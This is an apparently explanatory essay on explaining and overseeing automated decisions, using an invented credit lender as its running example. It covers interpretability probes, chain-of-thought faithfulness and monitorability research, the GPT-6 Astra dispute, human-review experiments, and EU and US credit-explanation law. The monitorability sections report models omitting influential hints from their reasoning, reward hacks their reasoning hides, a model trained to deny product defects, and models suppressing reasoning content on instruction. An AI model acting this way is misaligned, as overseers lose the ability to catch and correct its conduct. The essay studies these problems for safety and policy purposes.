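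Later work gives reasons to doubt the internal features themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use them to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple weighted formula trained directly on the network's raw activity, did better, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known components. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the components. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random patterns scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good for editing a model's behaviour. A sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found a unit the model uses. The Dallas result is stronger evidence because the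 swap produced a specific and correct prediction, though successful editing also proves less than it first seems to.

Probes have been more reliable, and their task is simpler. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used a probe to predict whether a small reasoning model's reply to a harmful request would be unsafe. On one standard set of requests, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe replies) was 71.4%. Two language models that read the text written so far scored 60.5% and 63.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe can warn the lender that a reply is likely to be bad, but it can't explain why, and someone must decide beforehand what it should look for.

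### Does the written reasoning match the real reasons?

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people can read it without special training, and it looks like the explanation the applicant wants. It is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer.

Anthropic's circuit tracing gave an early reason to be cautious about models' explanations of their own answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked afterwards how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn that method at school, and it appears often in the training data, but the network had not used it. The model gave this explanation after answering. A chain of thought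 comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be more reliable.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence they control. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked a multiple-choice question plainly, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. If the model switched from B to C, the hint was very probably the cause. The researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned the hint in such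 cases, correcting for answers that would have changed by chance.

When the models used a hint in the prompt to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the faithful ones, so readers can't take detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of faithful explanations at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

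The lender could run the same test by deleting the line about the phone. If refusals then become approvals, and the chain of thought never mentioned the line, the reasoning is unfaithful in the way that matters most to the applicant.

The hint test is severe because a model can use a hint without working anything out, so its text need not mention the hint. A task that takes many steps may leave more in the text. A newer test checks whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Anwar and colleagues cut chains of thought off at successive points, had the model continue from each, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than a set threshold. On difficult science questions, only 41.9% of the chains of thought from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, contained at least one such passage. On questions of ethical judgement, the figure for a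 smaller version of the model was 15.0%. The test requires strong statistical evidence for each passage and will miss some, but the results still suggest that much written reasoning does not change the answer.

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes require less than faithfulness. It proposes monitorability instead, the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. A chain of thought can leave out half of what influenced the model and still reveal that it is about to delete someone's files. The evidence for chains of thought is better by this standard. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The argument is sound for catching misconduct, but it doesn't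 apply to the refused applicant, because her complaint is about a reason that was left out.

### What makes the reasoning harder to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gave two reasons why the opportunity exists. A network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it must produce a token, so on difficult tasks it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models are also bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when instructed to.

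Both could change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured a proxy for each. The first, no-CoT capability, is how well a model does a task without writing any reasoning. The better it does, the less of its thinking has to appear in the text. The second, controllability, is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. The company examined how four parts of a model's development affect both measures.

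Pretraining is the first stage, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token) )

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing at random among ten options. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity and with some changes to the architecture (the layout of the network). Controllability can increase later through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and through training on text that other models have written.

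OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales toward more intelligent systems. The finding about perplexity is the most troubling of the four, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. Developers could hardly stop making their models better at prediction, though they could give up a particular architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds the same relationship between perplexity and monitorability in public data from several sources.

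OpenAI itself calls the proxies imperfect. No-CoT capability shows that a model could do a task without written reasoning, but not that it would do so when it has the chance to write. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, according to which the model generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed. The second proxy's weakness is that instructions about reasoning vary widely. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes the test, which pairs ordinary problems with demands such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model doesn't hide anything by writing in lowercase. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) separated the types of instruction across twelve models. The ability to add material or change style mostly went with better monitorability,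 and only the ability to leave things out was sometimes associated with worse monitorability.

The March results were also reassuring. None of the 13 models that OpenAI tested followed the instructions in more than 15.4% of cases, and one followed them in 0.1%. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a summary of the same research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its chains of thought but in 61.9% of its final answers. More reinforcement learning seemed to help, as controllability fell by more than a factor of ten over one open model's training. But by November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could raise it.

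The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards, and other results suggest that it does. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could make reasoning easier to monitor even when this wasn't a goal, though training with a longer text limit could reduce the gain. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself is more dangerous. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from the Gemini 4 Argon report in which a small training run did this. Reward hacks, where the model earned a high score without doing the task properly, became more common during the run, and the share that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

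OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought in this way, but it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A few accidents may do little harm, but they are a reason not to rely on policy alone, since the company with the most explicit policy had several.

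### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument became public in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was new. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models did. A few days earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI was using a secret technique. According to draganover, the report described a looped transformer, a network that runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If so, the first of Korbak's two reasons is weaker, because a looped network can do more steps of calculation before it has to produce any text.

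Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in *Red Alert* (2026) that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible, and that OpenAI was about to cross a red line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also found Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. But he thought the leak had briefly made things look even worse than they were, and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had hurried to correct misunderstandings before they set off a race to the bottom. If competitors believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they would have less reason to preserve their own. Pachocki had himself warned against such a race, and he co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to preserve monitorability.

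Outsiders had little evidence. As late as October, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) described the effect of looped networks on monitorability as largely unexplored, and aimed to provide the first systematic test. Even if Astra were confirmed to use a loop, outsiders would still not know how much of its reasoning had moved out of the text. A shorter chain of thought could mean that more of the reasoning is hidden, or only that the model needs fewer steps and wastes fewer words. Telling these apart would require comparing Astra's performance with and without written reasoning, and measuring how often a monitor that reads the text catches known misbehaviour.

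OpenAI has since published some of this. Its own researchers, including Pachocki, wrote the November study. draganover wants every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how base-model perplexity relates to the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI also proposed that safety standards use perplexity as a shared measure of model intelligence. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomed this and noted that the disclosure was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. A drawback of the proposal, given the November study's findings, is that a developer competing to lower its perplexity will also be training models that need to write less down.

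The problem extends beyond one company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The critics were therefore right that monitoring is getting harder, though the public evidence does not show how much of the change in Astra came from its architecture.

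### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues think that developers can do more than avoid damage. In their view, a chain of thought carries whatever helped the model score well in training, and nothing in that training requires it to carry what a monitor needs. They therefore add a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt earns this reward:

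reward = (1/length of answer) × [ log p(answer | own reasoning) − log average p(answer | each reasoning) ]

The average covers the reasoning from all the attempts, including the one being measured. Suppose the lender's model answers the same letter four times. A refusal from one attempt has a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is then 0.3, and the bracket is log(0.9/0.3) = log 3, or about 1.1. If all four chains of thought were the same boilerplate, the refusal would be equally likely after each, and the bracket would be zero.

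The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an answer, which discourages the model from using ordinary words with private meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

The researchers first tried this on models whose reasoning had already deteriorated. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly had lowered the monitorability of its text on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale from 0 to 4. The new stage recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Another model had learned to deny defects in products that customers asked about, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 39.5% of the denials. After the new stage, the model denied defects less than half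 as often, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials.

The method also helped with a small model whose reasoning had not been damaged. On the earlier set of harmful requests, the better of the two text monitors improved from 63.8% to 74.6% and the probe from 71.4% to 80.2%, although the chains of thought became shorter. The method had less effect on whether reasoning influences answers. On science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one influential passage rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

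These results are evidence that the decline is not inevitable. They do not contradict OpenAI's forecast, because the models were much smaller than Astra and the forecast is about what happens as models need written reasoning less. Anwar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the gains survive further training, particularly as models get better at working without a chain of thought.

The refused applicant would gain less than a monitor would. The reward measures how much the reasoning helps predict the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. If the model would refuse her letter on every attempt and in much the same words, the prompt alone is enough to predict the answer, so the reward is close to zero whatever the chain of thought contains. If the outcome varies, a chain of thought that focuses on her missed payment and ends in a refusal can earn a high reward even if the model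 refused her because of the line about her phone.

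## Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

The invented lender could have a credit officer check every refusal before it goes out. She might know something that isn't in the model's data, or notice a reason for refusal that makes no sense, and correct the result. Lawmakers often rely on this kind of review when they cannot expect anyone to understand the model.

### What counts as a human decision

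Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when a machine alone may make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a lender may still decide this way if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

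The restriction does not apply if a person really makes the decision. European regulators say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The Dutch data protection authority tried to make this concrete in a consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to the draft, a reviewer should consider all the relevant facts, including ones the algorithm never received, understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results, and have enough time for each case. She must also be allowed to overrule it, and do so when necessary.

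In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking Article 22 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the Article 22 breach to a "complete absence of human intervention".

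Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Even if the fine is upheld, it will not settle how much human review is enough, because the authority found that there had been none. An earlier case is more useful on that point. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that people had reviewed its decisions about drivers, because on the facts the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

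Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

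Some governments are moving to require less human involvement in automated decisions. Since February 2026 the United Kingdom has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let companies fully automate a decision even when a person could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Whether these changes let more mistakes through depends on how many mistakes human reviewers catch.

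### How good a reviewer has to be

The lender's formula was wrong on 100 of 1,000 past loans. Suppose a credit officer had reviewed them all and overturned 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones. The lender would have ended up with 105 errors, 60 that she missed and 45 that she introduced. That is five more than without her, even though she was eight times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

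If all errors are equally costly, a reviewer reduces their number only when:

c × e > s × (1 − e)

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right decisions that she wrongly overturns. To improve on a model that is wrong 10% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. When the model is wrong 30% of the time, two and a half times as likely is enough. A reviewer therefore finds it harder to improve on a good model than on a bad one, even if her own judgement is the same.

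Several things make it hard for her to tell the two kinds of decision apart. The first number she sees is usually the model's, and people tend to hold on to the first figure they are given. She may also have little time. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research on moderators at a large social network who typically had a few seconds for each post. If she has only the three features and the score of 47, she can repeat the calculation but has nothing to check it against. With a more complicated model, she could not even repeat the calculation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation called certain algorithms virtually impossible to follow.

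Non-intuitive inferences are also harder for reviewers to check. Doctors knew enough about asthma to distrust that pattern in the pneumonia model, but the credit officer knows nothing comparable about desktop computers. In a similar hiring case described in the Dutch draft, an assessor feels after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership, but an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership at 9 from a cover letter. The assessor may doubt her own impression, because a number is easier to defend than a feeling.

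If the reviewer ignored the device every time, she would be changing the rule, which the lender could do more reliably by deleting the term. Case-by-case review is better suited to catching exceptions than to correcting a rule that is wrong for everyone.

### Experiments with biased and readable models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. For some patients they also saw the predictions of an ordinary model, and for others those of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose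 pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

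The biased model harmed clinicians' diagnoses much more than the ordinary model helped them. Its explanations pointed to areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but they improved results by only about two points, a difference small enough to be chance. The survey was online and used written cases. Clinicians at a bedside might have been more careful, but they would also have been busier.

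A readable model does not necessarily help reviewers catch mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the main ones, people estimated New York apartment prices using a linear formula with either two or eight features, whose weights were either displayed or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see the weights were also worse at correcting large mistakes, such as the formula's price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from noticing how unusual the apartment was.

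The participants were members of the public, and a credit officer who used the same formula for years would probably learn where it fails. The result still limits how much we can expect from the readable models Rudin argues for. Caruana's doctors found the asthma pattern by studying the model before anyone used it, when they had time to ask where each term came from. Readability helped much less with the different task of reviewing one case after another.

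Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

The average includes both gains and losses. As the inequality above would lead us to expect, combinations generally gained when people were better than the AI and lost when they were worse. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and models have improved greatly since, so reviewers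 now have a harder standard to meet on many tasks.

### What newer studies add

Most of those experiments measured accuracy, but legislators often want reviewers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated by gender, and others got one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though the professionals' own prejudices still influenced them.

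This is close to the lender's situation, and it suggests that a credit officer who reviews one file at a time is unlikely to notice unfairness. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions. The refusal of a woman with a middling income looks much like the refusal of a man with one, so the reviewer would need to see the totals for women and men.

The AI Act treats awareness of automation bias as helpful. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who should have had that awareness, because they had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic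 reasoning, against 84.9% for the other half. The training did not make them immune to automation bias, but the results don't establish how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because the study included none.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, so the study is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a reviewer who is competent when a system is introduced may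 be less competent a few months later, and the lender would have no reason to notice.

### Trust without a check

One reliable effect of explanations is that people like them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study, reported in November 2026 by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of how it reached its recommendation.

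The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen their legitimacy, but it is also a reason for concern. The reported results do not distinguish correct rulings from incorrect ones, so they cannot show that the extra trust was warranted. Feeling treated with respect had the strongest influence, accounting for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can give people that feeling whether or not its ruling is right.

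The participants only imagined a ruling and said whether they would appeal, so people who lose real cases may behave differently. But if the effect carries over to real courts, explanations would discourage some people from appealing against mistaken rulings, and appeals are one of the main ways a human reviewer gets to see a mistake. Fewer appeals would be an improvement only if the ones that disappeared were mostly hopeless. To find out, researchers would have to give people explanations of both sound and faulty rulings and see whether trust fell for the faulty ones. Jabbour's experiment tested clinicians in roughly this way, and the explanations barely helped them.

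### Can review make a bad system acceptable?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that because the policies are written as if people could, they make it acceptable for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without addressing their problems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result.

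Article 22 shows how this could happen. Without a reviewer, the lender needs the applicant's consent or another exception. If a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the restriction no longer applies, even though the formula is the same and the decisions may be nearly the same. This objection weakens as the test of "meaningful" gets stricter, and the Amsterdam ruling shows that a court can reject a review that is only a formality. But the Dutch test mainly concerns the reviewer's working conditions. A credit officer could have time, training and full authority to overrule the model and still make its decisions slightly worse, as the one in the example did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself warns that focusing on the review process can distract an organisation from the possibility that the decision is unethical or that it should not be using an algorithm at all.

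Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to go ahead. This is sensible because the experiments show that intuition about what helps reviewers is often wrong.

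It is less clear what an agency should do when the evidence is poor and it will use some procedure regardless. Caseworkers without algorithms also make mistakes and have prejudices. Removing the reviewer would not fix a flawed system, and would leave nobody to hear that the facts were wrong. Green's argument is strongest against replacing checks of the system with human review, and weaker against doing both.

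### Conditions under which reviewers help

Human review is most promising when the reviewer has information the model lacks. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, an enormous claim turns out to be the result of a misplaced comma. Reviewers can make corrections like these without understanding how the model works. Such corrections also satisfy the inequality easily, because a reviewer who acts only on such facts will rarely overturn a correct decision.

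Reviewers must be able to act on what they know. The draft describes a manager who immediately sees that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never been shown how to correct the system. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, so that its number doesn't become their starting point. A fraud investigator could receive randomly chosen files along with those the algorithm selected, so that she can't assume every file is suspicious.

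Institutions also need to measure whether review works. Under the final Dutch guidance, they should monitor how often reviewers overrule the algorithm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A rate close to zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate alone is little evidence that review works. The credit officer in the example overruled 8.5% of decisions and still added errors. The lender would learn more by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones and counting how many of the mistakes she catches and how many correct decisions she overturns.

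Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that people and models can work well together in ordinary practice. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on a trial with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, a model scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read each of the others. Screening with the model found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice. False alarms were about as common, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

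The trial compared whole procedures, which is the comparison a hospital needs before choosing one, but it did not measure how many of the model's mistakes the radiologists caught. The radiologists also had advantages that the credit officer lacks. They could examine the image themselves, using a skill they had practised without the model, and biopsies later showed whether the women they recalled had cancer.

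The credit officer could telephone the refused applicant and might learn that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. Correcting it would raise the applicant's score from 47 to 55 and get her the loan.

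## What is a person entitled to be told, and is it enough to prove a decision wrong?

If no credit officer telephones the refused applicant, she has to find the bank's mistake about the missed payment herself. To do that, she needs to know what the bank recorded about her and how it used the record. European courts have been working out how much of this information people can demand, mostly in disputes about credit scores.

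### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes fully automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, people are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The invented lender calculates its own scores, so the applicant knows whom to ask. Many real lenders buy scores from a credit bureau. Suppose a bureau had calculated her score of 47 and the lender's computer refused everyone below 50. The bureau could reply that it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could reply that it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

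SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and left the decisions to its customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise the duty to explain would have fallen only on the lender, which usually doesn't have the information the bureau holds.

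### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the bureau sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

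An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also thought the bureau should give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

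The European court did not adopt that list, but held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. But complexity does not excuse a company from explaining anything, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used. The court based these requirements on the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision effectively by understanding the reasons for it. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score it had sent her.

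The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The invented lender might therefore meet its duty by listing the applicant's three features and telling her that she would have passed with another €6,000 of income. She would learn that the lender had used her device type, but not that a desktop computer would also have got her the loan. The court's objection to formulas also does not fit this lender well, because its formula is shorter than most explanations of it would be.

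Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The court held that national law cannot decide in advance, for every case, whether secrecy outweighs access. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Companies therefore no longer judge their own claims to secrecy, although the person may have to trust the authority's or court's assessment of material she cannot read.

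### The German judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated SCHUFA's formula and weights as a business secret since 2014. Lower courts began to depart from this after the Austrian case. In April 2025, for example, the regional court in Bayreuth required SCHUFA to explain how heavily it had weighted the data behind a score (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

The Federal Court returned to the subject on 21 October 2026 in four cases (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the stored data, the scores it had passed to customers over the previous year and a risk rating for each type of data. The types included past defaults, recent credit applications, amount of credit in use, length of credit history, and general data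 such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. The two sides still disagreed about how much each type affected the scores.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The court set aside an appeal court's rulings against it in Dresden and sent the cases back for a new hearing. Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA therefore does not have to provide more information for now. The court's reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. When a company accepted or rejected a customer because of the score, SCHUFA owes that customer an explanation of how it assessed each type of data and how much each assessment counted. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. The claimants must reword two requests that the court found too vague.

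Many consumers will be hindered more by having to show that the score was decisive than by secrecy. The bank knows how it used the score, but the consumer does not. In June 2025 the appeal court in Nuremberg placed the burden of proof on the consumer (OLG Nürnberg, 2025). It reasoned that the bureau could not be expected to help, because the bureau cannot see how its customers make their decisions either. According to FAZ's *BGH-Urteil*, the Federal Court also requires consumers to show that the score put them at a disadvantage, but held that the standard of proof must not be too strict. Rijo reports that the Federal Court named six appeal courts that had required too much proof.

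The Federal Court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a loan may therefore have no right to an explanation until a lender has turned her down. The lawyer Beata Hubrig criticises this delay in the title of her commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), or "Transparency only when it hurts". She writes that the judgments received little attention because SCHUFA was already replacing the disputed model, and that people who dismiss them as outdated overlook a dangerous precedent. SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, but the precedent will apply to that score too.

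Hubrig's concern is reasonable, because a consumer who discovers an error only after applying may already have lost the loan. The court's doubt has a basis in Article 15, which ties information about the logic to automated decisions. But the article requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a broader reading. In any event, the right to see one's own data does not depend on a refusal.

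### American notices and Article 86

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason even if she cannot tell whether hers was too long or too short.

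Under the commentary, a lender must also disclose a principal reason whose connection to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. If the device was a principal reason for the refusal, the invented lender would have to list it. The applicant would then learn that her device had counted against her, but not that it had lowered her score by six points or that those points had made the difference between approval and refusal.

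A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more helpful for finding mistakes. A lender that relied on a credit bureau's report must name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it.

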